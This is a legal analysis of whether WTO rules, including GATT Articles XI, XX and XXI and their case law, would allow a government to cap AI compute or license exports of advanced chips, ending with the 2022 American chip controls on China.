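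Applying the same conditions to domestic buyers would not help either. A note to Article III lets a member treat an internal rule as internal regulation even when it enforces the rule on imports at the border, but the GATT has no matching note for exports. The Japanese case points the same way. Canada and the Europeans argued that Japan discriminated by monitoring sales to some countries and not to others. The GATT panel declined to rule on this claim, which it considered no longer relevant because it had already found a breach of Article XI that existed "whether or not it was applied discriminatorily".

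Version B is actually worse than version A in one respect, because it restricts exports to every WTO member, including allies, while version A mainly gives the rival a reason to complain.

A state could avoid Article XI by regulating only how people use chips on its own territory, for example by capping the size of training runs. That would restrict no exports, but foreign buyers could still train whatever they liked. A cap on chip production would affect them too, and would be harder to challenge than an export licence. It would still carry some legal risk, because the 1988 panel counted the production cuts that MITI had encouraged as part of the system that restricted Japan's exports.

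## 1996 to 2026: could protecting life and health justify a compute limit?

A government that licenses chips to prevent harm from AI itself would most naturally invoke Article XX(b), the exception for protecting life and health. No government has yet used it to defend a limit on computing power before a WTO panel. The existing rulings concern asbestos, tyres, shrimp, seals and minerals, so they can be applied to chips only by analogy.

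The Appellate Body settled the order of the analysis in *US – Gasoline* (1996). In *US – Shrimp* (1998) the WTO Appellate Body reversed a panel for starting with the opening clause. A government relying on Article XX(b) has to show, in this order, that:

1. a risk to life or health exists, and it designed the measure to reduce that risk;
2. the measure is necessary, given the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much trade it restricts, and whether a less restrictive alternative would do as well;
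3. it applies the measure without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, and without a disguised restriction on trade.

Governments that invoke the WTO's general exceptions usually lose. Public Citizen, an American consumer group critical of the WTO, puts the failure rate at 96%. That figure probably overstates the difficulty for a well-designed measure, since governments tend to complain about measures that look protectionist. But some of the losing measures had a genuine aim and failed because of an exemption, and a compute limit could easily fail for the same reason.

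### What evidence of danger would be enough

France banned chrysotile asbestos, and Canada challenged the ban. Canada argued that the panel should have put a number on the risk and followed the preponderance of the scientific evidence. The WTO Appellate Body rejected both arguments in *EC – Asbestos* (2001), holding that a panel can assess a risk qualitatively and that a government may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion" even when most scientists disagree. It also held that each member chooses its own level of protection. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related health risks completely.

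This looks promising for AI, because qualified people disagree about the danger and nobody can calculate it reliably. But France's evidence was much stronger than the test required. All four experts the panel consulted agreed that asbestos endangers health, and international bodies had recognised since 1977 that it causes cancer. One of the three appeal judges called the evidence "practically overwhelming". The Appellate Body therefore never had to decide whether a minority opinion is enough when the existence of the danger is in dispute.

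A government limiting compute would have different evidence for different harms. For misuse, it can point to cyberattacks and diseases that already hurt people, but it must show that a model trained on a large cluster would make them worse. Loss of human control has not yet killed anyone, so the government would have to rely on predictions, which are admissible. In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the WTO Appellate Body accepted that the results of some measures, such as those against climate change, become visible only with time. A government can defend such a measure with projections, or with reasoning from hypotheses that are "tested and supported by sufficient evidence".

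The exporting state would have to argue that the cluster makes a certain training run possible, that such a run produces certain abilities, and that those abilities endanger lives. It could test the first two claims on existing models. For loss of control, the third would depend mostly on expert testimony. A panel that followed *EC – Asbestos* would probably accept that a risk exists if respected scientists said so, but be harder to persuade that this limit reduces it.

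The exporting state may set a cautious compute cap, but it needs a reason for the level it chooses. In the asbestos case, the panel found that nobody had identified a safe level of exposure for the cancers asbestos causes, which made a ban easy to defend. A cap on training runs implies that smaller runs are acceptable, so a complainant would ask why the cap is set at that level.

Much of the feared harm would start in the buyer's country, and the nearest case on harm outside a state's own territory is *US – Shrimp*. The United States barred imports of shrimp from countries that did not make their trawlers protect sea turtles, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body declined to say whether Article XX has a territorial limit. It found a "sufficient nexus" between the turtles and the United States because the turtles migrate and all the species concerned occur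 in American waters. It was applying paragraph (g), on exhaustible natural resources, but the same question is unsettled for paragraph (b). A state worried about AI can argue that an attack through the internet or an engineered disease would reach its own people. Its argument would be weaker if only people in the buyer's country were at risk.

The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's view that a member may never make trade conditional on another country adopting its policies. It said such conditions may be a common feature of measures under Article XX. A member that attaches safety conditions to chip sales is therefore not automatically barred from relying on Article XX.

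### Whether safety was really the purpose

The United States lost its most recent general-exceptions case because a WTO panel didn't believe its account of what the measure was for. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave clean-energy projects a bonus tax credit if they used American steel and iron and a minimum share of American manufactured parts. China complained, and the panel issued its report on 30 January 2026. The United States did not contest the breach. Its only defence was Article XX(a), on public morals, according to Galbraith and Wu's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (2026). The United States argued that forced labour, theft, unfair competition and coercion offend American morals, and that China had used them to dominate renewable energy.

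China and the panel both accepted that American public morals cover forced labour and theft, but the panel was not persuaded that they cover unfair competition and coercion. Zhou (2026) explains in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* that American law prohibits some unfair competition, but the United States complained of a broader range of Chinese conduct than the law covers. China also submitted executive orders in which the United States subsidised its own industries to regain dominance. Galbraith and Wu note that these industries included AI and semiconductors.

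The panel then held that Congress had not designed the bonus to protect morals of any kind:

- Neither the Act nor its regulations mentioned morals, and senior officials had described the credits as industrial strategy.
- A project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit.
- Steel from American allies that also oppose forced labour disqualified a project from the bonus, just as Chinese steel did.

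Because the defence failed at this point, the panel did not rule on necessity or the opening clause. The US trade representative's office called it "absurd" that the panel had questioned America's concern for fair competition (USTR, 2026). The United States has appealed (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*), so the panel's findings remain unadopted, but another panel could still find the reasoning persuasive.

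The panel based its "objective and independent assessment" on the measure's text, legislative history, design and expected operation. It was interpreting paragraph (a), but the same approach very likely applies to health, because the panel took its framework from a dispute over Turkish rules on medicines, and the earlier asbestos panel asked whether France's policy was one "designed to protect human life or health".

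Version A of the running example, aimed at one rival country, would do badly here. The complainant would quote ministers' speeches about winning the AI race and point out that buyers in every other country can still train whatever they like. Version B covers every buyer, so its design matches its stated purpose. Its government should still write the danger from AI into the law from the start, because a record mostly about competition would defeat the defence, even though a second motive alone need not.

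A government might also plead public morals, arguing that it is wrong to build a system nobody can control. Panels give members a lot of room to define their own morals, and domestic law is good evidence of them. A state that prohibited training such systems at home would have that evidence, but one that subsidised its own companies to train them would be in roughly the position of the United States in 2026. This argument too is therefore available mainly to version B.

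The United States had itself treated security and morals separately. USTR (2025) told the panel that another provision, which excluded certain foreign suppliers from a clean vehicle credit, was a matter of national security. After Congress ended that credit, China dropped its challenge to it, so the panel did not rule on the security argument.

### Would the limit be necessary?

The importance of the aim is easy to establish. The Appellate Body has described protecting life and health from serious disease as "vital and important in the highest degree", and the more important the aim, the more readily a panel accepts a measure as necessary. Necessity is still hard to show, because the Appellate Body reads "necessary" as much closer to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution".

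Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres is a good model for the question of contribution, because a retreaded tyre, like a chip, does no harm when it arrives. Retreaded tyres wear out sooner than new ones. Brazil argued that importing them produced more waste tyres, which can catch fire and provide breeding grounds for mosquitoes that carry dengue and malaria. The European Communities called these risks very indirect and wanted the panel to calculate how many waste tyres the ban would prevent. The Appellate Body did not require a calculation, though it said that estimates would have strengthened the findings. It did require a measure this restrictive to be apt to make a "material contribution" to its aim, not just a marginal one. The ban met this test, partly because it belonged to a wider strategy that also barred imports of used tyres and made manufacturers and importers collect old ones.

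Version B would be part of such a strategy, since it combines a cap with declared sites, reports and inspections, and also applies at home. But the limit may contribute very little if another country sells similar chips without conditions, and a fixed cap covers less of the danger each year as algorithms improve. The government would need to show that customers cannot simply buy elsewhere and that it reviews the cap.

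Version A contributes less. It might stop some misuse by one country's buyers, if they cannot get the chips through a third country. It does nothing about an accident or a loss of control in any other country, including the exporting state. The exporting government could hardly claim to have chosen a very high level of protection while leaving most of the world's training runs unrestricted.

Version A restricts trade less in one respect, since it affects only one destination. Version B affects all of them, but a buyer who accepts the conditions still gets the chips, whereas Brazil's ban was meant to shut out retreaded tyres from most countries completely.

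The last part of the necessity test compares the measure with alternatives, which the complainant has to propose. Each must restrict trade less and still achieve the level of protection the defending state has chosen. The Appellate Body added in *US – Gambling* (2005), a services case about online betting, that an alternative doesn't count if it is "merely theoretical" or would impose an undue burden, such as prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties. The word "necessary" also appears in GATS Article XIV, so a government limiting rented compute would face much the same test.

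For version B, a complainant would probably suggest some of the following:

| Alternative | The exporting state's likely answer |
|---|---|
| Reports and inspections without a cap | These are already part of the policy, and without the cap a buyer could openly carry out a dangerous run. |
| Safety standards for finished models | They apply only after someone has created the dangerous system. |
| Metering built into the chips | It is not reliable yet, and would still need a rule about how much compute is too much. |
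| A cap on training at home only | Buyers abroad could train the same systems with exported chips. |

Rulings support the first two answers. In the tyre case, the Appellate Body refused to treat measures Brazil already used alongside the ban as substitutes for it, because removing one part of the policy would weaken the whole. It also agreed that preventing waste suited Brazil's aim better than burning or burying it afterwards. The answer on metering will weaken as the technology improves, so a limit that is necessary today may be harder to defend once the meters work.

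The hardest alternative to answer is a form of monitoring that lets a buyer exceed the cap if inspectors are present throughout and the buyer takes strict precautions. Canada proposed a similar alternative, called "controlled use", in the asbestos case. The panel found that controlled use had not yet been shown to be effective, that it could leave a significant risk even when people applied it carefully, and that it was especially doubtful for builders and home improvers. The Appellate Body held that France did not have to accept an alternative that continued the risk it wanted to halt.

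A frontier AI company is easier to supervise than thousands of builders, so the complainant could argue that controlled use would work better for compute. Version B already relies partly on supervision, because its government trusts inspectors to detect runs above the cap. The government would have to explain why inspectors can check the size of a run but can't make a larger one safe. A plausible explanation is that counting operations is much easier than predicting what a new model will do. But if developers could show that certain safeguards reliably work, a flat cap would start to look unnecessary.

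### Must buyers at home face the same limits?

The Chinese minerals cases are the closest in form to a chip limit because they concerned exports. China argued that mining and processing the minerals caused pollution that harmed people's health. In *China – Raw Materials*, it used this argument to defend measures including export duties on coke, magnesium, manganese and zinc scrap, according to Third World Network. The panel found that environmental or conservation grounds did not justify China's export quotas, according to Eurasia Review's *WTO Panel Report On Export Restrictions Of Raw Material In China*. In *China – Rare Earths*, China defended its duties with the health argument and its quotas with a conservation argument under paragraph (g) (Murphy, 2014). The panel rejected both arguments, according to the legal site JD Supra.

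Part of the reason was specific to China, which had made extra promises about export duties when it joined the WTO. The Appellate Body found no textual basis for applying Article XX to those promises. Bond and Trachtman criticise that reading as too narrow in *China–Rare Earths*. The panel considered the health defence anyway, according to the American Society of International Law's *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*.

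The health argument also has a weakness, whatever weight the panels gave it. A mine pollutes its surroundings whether the buyer of the ore is Chinese or foreign, so making foreigners pay more is a poor way to protect people nearby. An AI-safety limit links the export to the harm more closely, because the danger moves with the chips. But the same reasoning weakens the case of a state that restricts only foreign buyers, since a cluster in its own capital is at least as dangerous to its people as one abroad.

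Paragraph (g) expressly requires a member to also restrict domestic production or consumption, and the WTO panel report on rare earths, *China* (2014), examines that point separately for each group of minerals. Paragraph (b) has no such words, but the opening clause has a similar effect because it prohibits arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. Since *US – Gasoline*, the Appellate Body has accepted that this discrimination can be between the regulating country and its trading partners, as well as between those partners. If the conditions that make a large training run dangerous exist at home, exempting domestic buyers needs a safety-related justification, and it is hard to think of one.

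Equal limits need not be in the same law. The United States regulated its own trawlers under a separate act two years before it restricted shrimp imports, and the Appellate Body considered the import rule even-handed in principle. A government could likewise cap training at home through an AI statute and license exports through its customs rules, so long as the two limits match.

### Exemptions and the opening clause

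Three measures, including the American shrimp rule, failed the opening clause even though the Appellate Body had accepted their aims. The WTO's guide to its own work quotes the conclusion that the shrimp rule's aim was legitimate but that the United States had applied the rule with "arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination". One fault was that the rule could exclude shrimp from an uncertified country even if the fishermen had used the same methods as Americans. A chip rule would have the same fault if it refused buyers because of the country they were in, even when they met every safety condition.

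Brazil's ban failed because it exempted Brazil's partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. Uruguay had successfully challenged the ban before a Mercosur tribunal, so Brazil let in retreaded tyres from the bloc. The panel accepted the exemption because few tyres came in that way and Brazil was obeying a ruling. The Appellate Body reversed that finding. It held that Brazil's reason, though sensible, was not enough because it had nothing to do with health and the exemption worked against the ban's aim "to however small a degree".

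The third was the European Union's ban on seal products. The WTO's *EC* (2021), a summary of the 2014 *EC – Seal Products* ruling, reports that the Appellate Body found the ban necessary to protect public morals. The ban failed because its exception for products of Inuit hunts in practice favoured Greenland over Canada and Norway. According to ASIL's *Sealing the Deal*, the EU had not tried to improve the treatment of animals in those hunts, the exception's wording could let in products of commercial hunts, and the EU could have done more to help Canadian Inuit qualify.

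Under these rulings, version A would probably fail even if a panel found it necessary. The exporting state singles out one country because it is a rival, and rivalry is unrelated to life and health in the sense of Article XX(b). The state could reply that the rival is more likely to misuse AI. It would then have to explain why it imposes no conditions on careless or criminal buyers elsewhere, and a panel might well think it was really making a security argument. A connection with safety is needed but may not be enough, because in *US – Shrimp* the Appellate Body refused to let a measure's aim justify discrimination by itself.

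Version B could pass, provided the government keeps to it when companies ask for favours. Suppose it let one domestic company exceed the cap to keep up with foreign competitors. The opening clause concerns discrimination between countries, and an exemption open only to a domestic firm discriminates between the exporting country and the rest. The reason for the exemption would be commercial, and under the tyre ruling it would not matter that only one company benefited. An exemption for the state's own military laboratories has a similar problem, because its reason is defence. The government might try to justify that exemption separately under the security exception.

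Exemptions related to the danger are safer. The American shrimp rule exempted farmed shrimp and shrimp caught by artisanal methods, and the Appellate Body approved of this because neither harms turtles. A compute limit could similarly exempt clusters that engineers have made incapable of frontier training, if buyers in every country could qualify. The seal ruling suggests making sure that they can qualify in practice too. If the exporting state sent inspectors only to allied countries, or took a year longer to approve sites in poor ones, version B would begin to discriminate even if its text stayed the same.

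If an exemption fails the test in the opening clause, the state loses its defence for the whole measure, but it can usually fix the problem by ending the exemption and keeping the limit.

The ban on disguised restrictions on trade is a smaller problem for version B. In the tyre case, the panel doubted that Brazil was protecting its retreaders, partly because Brazil also barred imports of the used tyres they could have used as raw material. Similarly, a cap that costs the exporting state's own AI companies money is good evidence that the state is not protecting them.

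Even a government that satisfied all of Article XX could face a complaint under Article XXIII that it had taken away a benefit without breaking a rule. In the asbestos case, the European Communities argued that health measures should be immune from such complaints. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the article covers "any measure", but it called the remedy exceptional. By its count in 2001, only six of fourteen such claims had succeeded. Countries usually base these claims on having expected to sell more after another country cut its tariffs. A country that cannot buy chips has no obvious expectation of that sort, so its claim would be unlikely to succeed.

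## 2019 to 2022: the first rulings on the security exception

A compute restriction aimed at one rival would probably fail under Article XX because it discriminates. Article XXI, the security exception, has no test for discrimination, so a government that wanted such a limit would rely on that article instead. Until 2019 nobody could say how a panel would respond. Panels then issued seven reports in less than four years, on four disputes:

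| Dispute | Measure | Did the exception apply? | What happened to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, April 2019 | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Yes | WTO members adopted it on 26 April 2019 |
| *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights*, June 2020 | Treatment of a Qatari broadcaster | To one measure but not the other | Saudi Arabia appealed, and Qatar ended the case in April 2022 |
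| *US – Steel and Aluminium*, December 2022 (four reports) | Tariffs on imported metals | No | The United States appealed in January 2023 |
| *US – Origin Marking*, December 2022 | "China" labels on goods from Hong Kong | No | The United States appealed in January 2023 |

All seven reports deal with the emergency clause or the same words in the WTO's treaty on intellectual property. None is about an export control. Because the Appellate Body has no members, an appeal leaves a report unadopted indefinitely, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". Only the Russian report has formal legal force, and only between Russia and Ukraine.

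### Who decides whether there is an emergency

The first panel saw three ways to read the words "which it considers" in Article XXI(b), according to the extracts from its report in Weiler and colleagues. On the narrowest reading, a member decides only whether its action is necessary. On the second, it also decides what its essential security interests are. On the widest, it also decides whether its action falls under one of the three headings (fissionable materials, military supply, and war or other emergency), so declaring an emergency would be enough to establish that one exists.

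Russia and the United States both defended the widest reading. The United States made its most detailed argument in the dispute over labels on goods from Hong Kong, which is a WTO member separately from China. The panel report in that dispute, the WTO's *United States* (2022), discusses the grammar at length. The United States argued that "which it considers" opens a single relative clause that runs to the end of each heading. The member itself would then judge both whether its action is necessary and whether it fits a heading, for example by relating to arms or coming during an emergency. The headings would guide the member's decision, and a panel would have nothing to check. The United States also cited a rule that a participial phrase normally describes the nearest noun. "Relating to the traffic in arms" would then describe the member's "interests", the word just before it, and so be part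 of what the member considers.

Hong Kong replied that the relative clause ends at "interests" and that each heading refers back to the word "action". On this reading, the member must consider the action necessary, and the action must actually fall under a heading.

The panel agreed with Hong Kong, mainly because of the third heading. Even the United States accepted that "taken in time of war" describes an action, since an interest cannot be "taken" in that sense. The American reading of the text as a single clause therefore fails for the third heading, which covers emergencies and was the one in dispute. That reading also requires "considers" to apply first to "necessary" and then to "taken", but the second use would need extra words such as "and to be".

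The panel in the Russian case relied less on grammar. It accepted that the words could be given the widest reading, but reasoned that the headings would limit nothing if each member decided for itself whether one applied. The panel added that governments had negotiated the WTO treaties to make trade secure and predictable, and that trade would be neither if a member could escape its obligations just by invoking the exception. It thought the drafting history supported its reading, and found no common view in what governments had said about the article since 1947.

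The panels' reading is better, although grammar alone does not settle the matter. The American reading gives the headings only a very small role, and it is hard to see why governments would have negotiated a list of circumstances that constrained nobody.

The panel in the Russian case also interpreted "relating to", the phrase that introduces the two headings other than emergencies. It said the phrase requires an objective connection between the action and the materials or traffic concerned. It took this from *US – Shrimp*, where the Appellate Body had asked for a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". None of the seven reports applied the military-supply clause, but a state defending chip controls under it should expect a panel to examine the connection for itself.

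### No jurisdiction, or nothing to judge

Russia and the United States read Article XXI the same way but drew different conclusions. Russia said that once it had invoked the article, the panel lacked jurisdiction (legal power over the dispute) and should only record the invocation.

The United States, a third party in that case, at first told the panel that the panel lacked the authority to review the matter. It later clarified that the panel did have jurisdiction to hear the dispute, but that the dispute was non-justiciable because there were no legal criteria for judging what a member considers essential to its security.

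The two positions lead to almost the same result, because in both cases the panel makes no finding on whether the member broke a rule. In the Hong Kong case, the United States asked the panel to report only that the United States had invoked the exception. But it accepted that a panel could hear a complaint about a lost benefit under Article XXIII and assess how much the complaining country had lost. Leddy had mentioned that kind of redress in 1947. Under the American view, a country cut off from chips would still have a claim, though probably a weak one.

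International tribunals have an inherent power to determine their own jurisdiction, and the panel in the Russia case had to interpret Article XXI to exercise it. The panel found that the headings describe objective facts. It therefore rejected Russia's plea, and it also rejected the American argument to the extent that it relied on the clause being wholly self-judging.

### Ukrainian goods at the Russian border

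After Ukraine changed its government in February 2014, it chose closer economic ties with the European Union over joining Russia's Eurasian Economic Union. Russia annexed Crimea, fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine, and several countries imposed sanctions on Russia.

From January 2016, Russia required Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan by road or rail to enter through Belarus rather than directly from Ukraine, with identification seals and registration cards. That July it banned the transit of many goods unless it gave special permission. Ukraine brought a WTO complaint in September.

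Russia did not answer Ukraine's claims that it had broken the rules, and it barely described the emergency. Instead, its representative asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour suffers unrest, loses control of its border as refugees cross it, and imposes sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this resembled the facts, the representative pointed to a paragraph in a Ukrainian trade document that mentioned the annexation of Crimea.

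The panel had to construct a test from the text. The panel in the Saudi case later arranged its reasoning into four steps:

1. **An emergency exists.** The term refers generally to armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state". Political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to defence or military interests, or to interests in maintaining law and public order.
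2. **The member acted during the emergency.** This is a question of dates.
3. **The member has stated its essential security interests.** These are interests relating to the "quintessential functions of the state", namely protecting its territory and population from external threats and maintaining law and public order at home. It is generally for each member to define its own, but it must state them well enough "to demonstrate their veracity".
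4. **The measure has a plausible connection with those interests.** It fails if it is "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that nobody could plausibly believe the member adopted it to protect them.

The third and fourth steps rest on good faith, a duty that applies to all treaties. The panel's example of bad faith was a member that relabels ordinary trade interests as essential security interests to escape its obligations. The panel also required a member to state the interests at stake more specifically the further the emergency is from armed conflict or a collapse of public order.

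If a measure passes all four steps, the member alone decides whether it is necessary. The complainant cannot defeat the measure by proposing a less restrictive alternative, as it could under Article XX. This is probably the security exception's greatest advantage for a government limiting compute, which would not have to prove that a cap works better than supervising training runs.

Russia met the panel's test for the security exception. By December 2016 the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and the sanctions were further evidence of its seriousness. The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible, so a state can apparently rely on an emergency it created. The panel called Russia's account of its security interests "minimally satisfactory", which was enough only because the situation was so close to war. The restrictions applied to goods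 crossing a troubled border, so they were obviously connected to that border's security.

The European Union had asked the panel to check whether a measure was capable of protecting the security interest and whether the member had considered the effects on third countries. The panel required only that the measure plausibly protect the interest.

### A pirate broadcaster in Saudi Arabia

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. Qatar denied this. beIN, a sports broadcaster based in Doha, then found a pirate channel called beoutQ showing its programmes. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia had made it practically impossible for beIN to hire Saudi lawyers and sue, and had refused to prosecute beoutQ.

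Saudi Arabia refused to deal with Qatar even in the proceedings, so WTO staff passed documents between them. Saudi Arabia relied on the security exception in the intellectual property treaty. Unlike Russia, it accepted that a panel could review whether it was acting in good faith.

The panel found that an emergency existed. It agreed that breaking off all relations could be regarded as "the ultimate State expression" of one. Japan had objected that this was circular, since a government could create its own excuse by breaking off relations. The panel partly avoided this problem by also relying on the gravity of the accusations, without deciding whether they were true, and on the similar actions of other states in the region.

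Saudi Arabia met the third step easily by saying that it was protecting itself "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism". The panel saw no basis for demanding more precision, and explained that the purpose of this step is to give it something to compare the measure with. By that standard, one sentence describing a danger from AI would probably be enough, if the government had first shown that there was an emergency.

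Only one of the two measures passed the fourth step. Saudi Arabia's policy was to end all contact between its people and Qataris, and it had already expelled Qatari nationals. Keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari company was plausibly part of that policy, but letting beoutQ operate was not. Saudi authorities could have prosecuted the pirates without contacting any Qataris, since the football bodies UEFA and FIFA and others had supplied evidence of their own. The piracy also harmed rights holders in countries that had no part in the quarrel.

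This is the only measure in the seven reports that failed for lack of a plausible connection. The United Arab Emirates, which had also cut ties with Qatar, fairly described the requirement as "a very low bar". But a government can still fail it if part of its security policy does nothing for the policy's stated purpose.

### Steel and aluminium

In 2018 the United States imposed extra duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. Its Commerce Department had concluded that imports, driven partly by worldwide overcapacity, were weakening industries the country would need in a crisis. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a complaint.

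The United States maintained that the panels could not review its decision. It cited the global surplus of metal, and steel-producing countries' failure to reduce it, as evidence of an emergency. The panels required a situation as serious for international relations as war, or nearly so, and found that market conditions did not meet that standard. In China's case, the WTO (2022) report concluded that the United States had not taken the measures "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The duties therefore remained in breach of the most-favoured-nation rule and American tariff commitments. Third World Network reported that the other three reports reached the same result and that all four recommended that the United States bring the measures into line with the GATT.

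Speekenbrink had worried about this kind of claim in 1947. A government can have a real concern about its ability to supply itself without facing an emergency in its relations with other states. The same would be true of a state that restricted chip exports mainly to keep its own AI industry ahead.

### Hong Kong and the meaning of an emergency

In July 2020, after China had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, President Trump decided that the territory was no longer autonomous enough for separate treatment. US customs then announced that goods made there had to be marked "China" instead of "Hong Kong" (case note, *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*). Hong Kong complained, and the panel found that the United States treated its products less favourably than those of other countries.

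The WTO panel then had to decide whether there was an "emergency in international relations", a phrase it defined more fully than any earlier panel had. The French and Spanish texts, which have the same authority as the English, use "grave tension internationale" and "grave tensión internacional". Dictionaries in those languages define "tension" as a state that threatens to break, or as latent hostility. Reading the three texts together, the panel concluded that an emergency must be "of the utmost gravity", meaning that dealings among states, or with other international actors, must have reached "a breakdown or near-breakdown".

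It compared this to a thermometer, with friendly relations at one end and complete breakdown at the other. Most political tensions, even serious ones, are too far from breakdown to count. The further a situation is from war or a comparable threat to peace, the more a member has to explain why relations are close to breakdown. The sliding scale in the Russian case instead required the member to say more about its own interests. A state facing an unusual emergency may now have to do both.

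In other respects the definition is wider than the Russian panel's. That panel had tied an emergency to defence and military interests or to law and public order. The Hong Kong panel expected that an emergency would normally involve defence matters, but did not hold that it must. The emergency also doesn't have to begin on the member's own territory or in its own dealings with the other country. A war between two states can create an emergency for a third, as in Leddy's example from 1947. A panel considers only how far relations have deteriorated, whatever the cause.

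The United States submitted a large file of laws, official reports, foreign governments' statements and press articles. It argued that the loss of freedom and democracy in Hong Kong was an emergency in itself. Most of the file described events in Hong Kong, but the panel wanted to know how those events had affected international relations.

The United States had stopped training Hong Kong's police and had changed its rules on extradition and on some exports. Other governments had made it easier for Hong Kong residents to emigrate. The European Union, a third party in the case, told the panel that there were significant signs of an emergency. But the State Department's report for 2021 listed areas in which Washington and Hong Kong still cooperated. Trade had continued largely as before and at the same tariffs, and when Congress authorised sanctions in 2020, it expressly excluded sanctions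 on imported goods. The panel had no evidence of any measures against China itself.

The panel contrasted this with the earlier cases. The General Assembly had recognised armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and Saudi Arabia had broken off all relations with Qatar. Nothing comparable had happened here, so the United States lost at the first step. The panel stressed that it was not questioning the importance of human rights or a member's freedom to count them among its essential security interests, and it did not reach the question of what those interests were.

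The American defence may have made this result more likely. The blog post *If I were an Appellate Body. Post 1* (2023) argues that the December 2022 reports can be understood only in light of the American claim that such disputes are non-justiciable. The panel noted that the United States had argued mainly about the threat to its own interests. Because the United States denied that anyone else could judge whether an emergency existed, it had little reason to prove that relations had nearly broken down. A defendant that argued the same facts differently might have made a stronger case, but would probably still have lost.

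### The American refusal

When WTO members met to adopt the Russian report in April 2019, the United States objected that governments had understood for over 70 years that each could judge its own security. Its representative complained that the panel had dismissed this reading in a couple of sentences and had drawn conclusions about the whole article from the emergency clause alone. The Hong Kong panel's long grammatical analysis reads almost like an answer to that complaint.

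The American representative had a stronger point about Russia's defence. If a panel may review whether an emergency exists, the defendant ought to prove that it does, and Russia had offered little more than a hypothetical question. The representative said the panel had "made Russia's case for it", which is largely true. The panel's justification was that everyone knew what had happened in Crimea. A state that limits compute because of a danger that experts dispute could not expect a panel to make its case in the same way.

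Two years later the government put its objection in more general terms. USTR's opening statement to the Hong Kong panel, *United States* (2021), describes the scope of a member's security interests as "an inherently political and subjective judgment". A panel could review that judgement only by substituting its own. After the ruling, The Spokesman-Review reported, a spokesman for the trade representative said the United States would keep the labels and would not "cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters to the WTO". USTR's page on the dispute, *Origin Marking Requirement*, lists the case as pending.

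Other governments defended review by panels. Ukraine argued that without it the defendant would decide the outcome of its own case, even though members have promised not to settle disputes unilaterally. The European Union said that unlimited discretion invites abuse. Australia emphasised that the text requires panels to defer to a member's view of what is necessary, but did not consider this deference absolute. Mexico endorsed the rule that a government must explain itself more fully when its emergency is less like a war.

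Few members now support the American position that the exception is self-judging. In the Saudi case, only Bahrain joined the United States in taking it. In the Hong Kong case, every third party that addressed the question, including China, disagreed with the United States. China had already said in the Russian case that the panel could review the exception, though it urged "extreme caution" and said that members had sole discretion over their own security interests.

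Russia first argued that the panel had no jurisdiction, but after winning the case it called the report well balanced and asked the WTO's members to adopt it. It then supported review in the Hong Kong case. The United States could reply that the European Union and Canada had also changed their minds, since both took the American view when other members complained about their security measures. Governments seem to treat the exception as self-judging when they are defendants. This weakens the claim that members have always shared the American understanding, but it also suggests that some of today's supporters of review may be less supportive when a panel examines their own export controls.

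### When a state may act, and how

Some trade scholars accept that panels may review the exception but criticise them for focusing on when a state may take a security measure and hardly considering how it should do so. In the five reports on American measures, the panels stopped once they found no emergency, so they never examined what the United States was trying to protect or whether its measures suited that aim.

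In the case of the steel duties, a panel could have learned a good deal about whether security was the real reason by asking what the government wanted the tariff to achieve. If the aim was to produce more steel at home, economists would normally recommend a subsidy, which raises production without raising prices for buyers. If the aim was to depend less on foreign steel, a tariff makes more sense, because it also reduces purchases from abroad. But proof that the tariff was well chosen would not have helped the United States, because there was no emergency.

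The criticism is a little too sweeping, because the Saudi panel examined how the two measures served their purpose and rejected one of them. But it is right about the main weakness of the Hong Kong ruling, which is that a state's restraint weakens its defence. The Hong Kong panel treated the narrowness of the American measures, and the cooperation that continued alongside them, as evidence that relations had not broken down. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties, and the panel in its case found that there was an emergency. A government reading both reports might conclude that the safest way to defend one restriction is to impose many more.

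That lesson is awkward for anyone designing a compute restriction. Such a restriction works best as a narrow measure between states that still talk to each other, because inspectors need permission to visit data centres. The panel would presumably answer that such states can negotiate, or can use Article XX if lives are at risk. That answer is reasonable for labels on goods, but less satisfactory for a danger that a government wants to prevent before it damages international relations.

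A member must also act during the emergency, and none of the panels decided how far in advance it may act. The phrases "latent armed conflict" and "near-breakdown" mean that a state need not wait for fighting to start. But both describe relations that are already very bad, so they do not obviously cover a state that is on tolerable terms with its neighbours and expects the emergency to come later.

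## 2022 to 2025: chip controls on China and the military-supply clause

A government can rely on the military-supply clause, GATT Article XXI(b)(ii), in peacetime and without an emergency. That makes it the natural defence for the best-known compute restriction, the American controls on advanced chips bound for China. China complained to the WTO about those controls in December 2022. If a panel hears the case, it may be the first to apply the clause.

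### The American controls

The US Commerce Department issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China certain advanced computing chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment, and officials were to refuse applications by default. The rule also covered some foreign goods made with American technology, and it restricted how Americans, including those abroad, could help Chinese factories make certain chips. The department also added Chinese chip companies to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that it considers security concerns.

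*Chip Security* (Kim, 2025) reports that officials justified the controls by saying China was using advanced chips to modernise its armed forces, to build autonomous military systems and AI surveillance tools, and to design and test nuclear, hypersonic and missile weapons. Apart from surveillance, these reasons all concern a rival's military, and none concerns AI systems that nobody can control.

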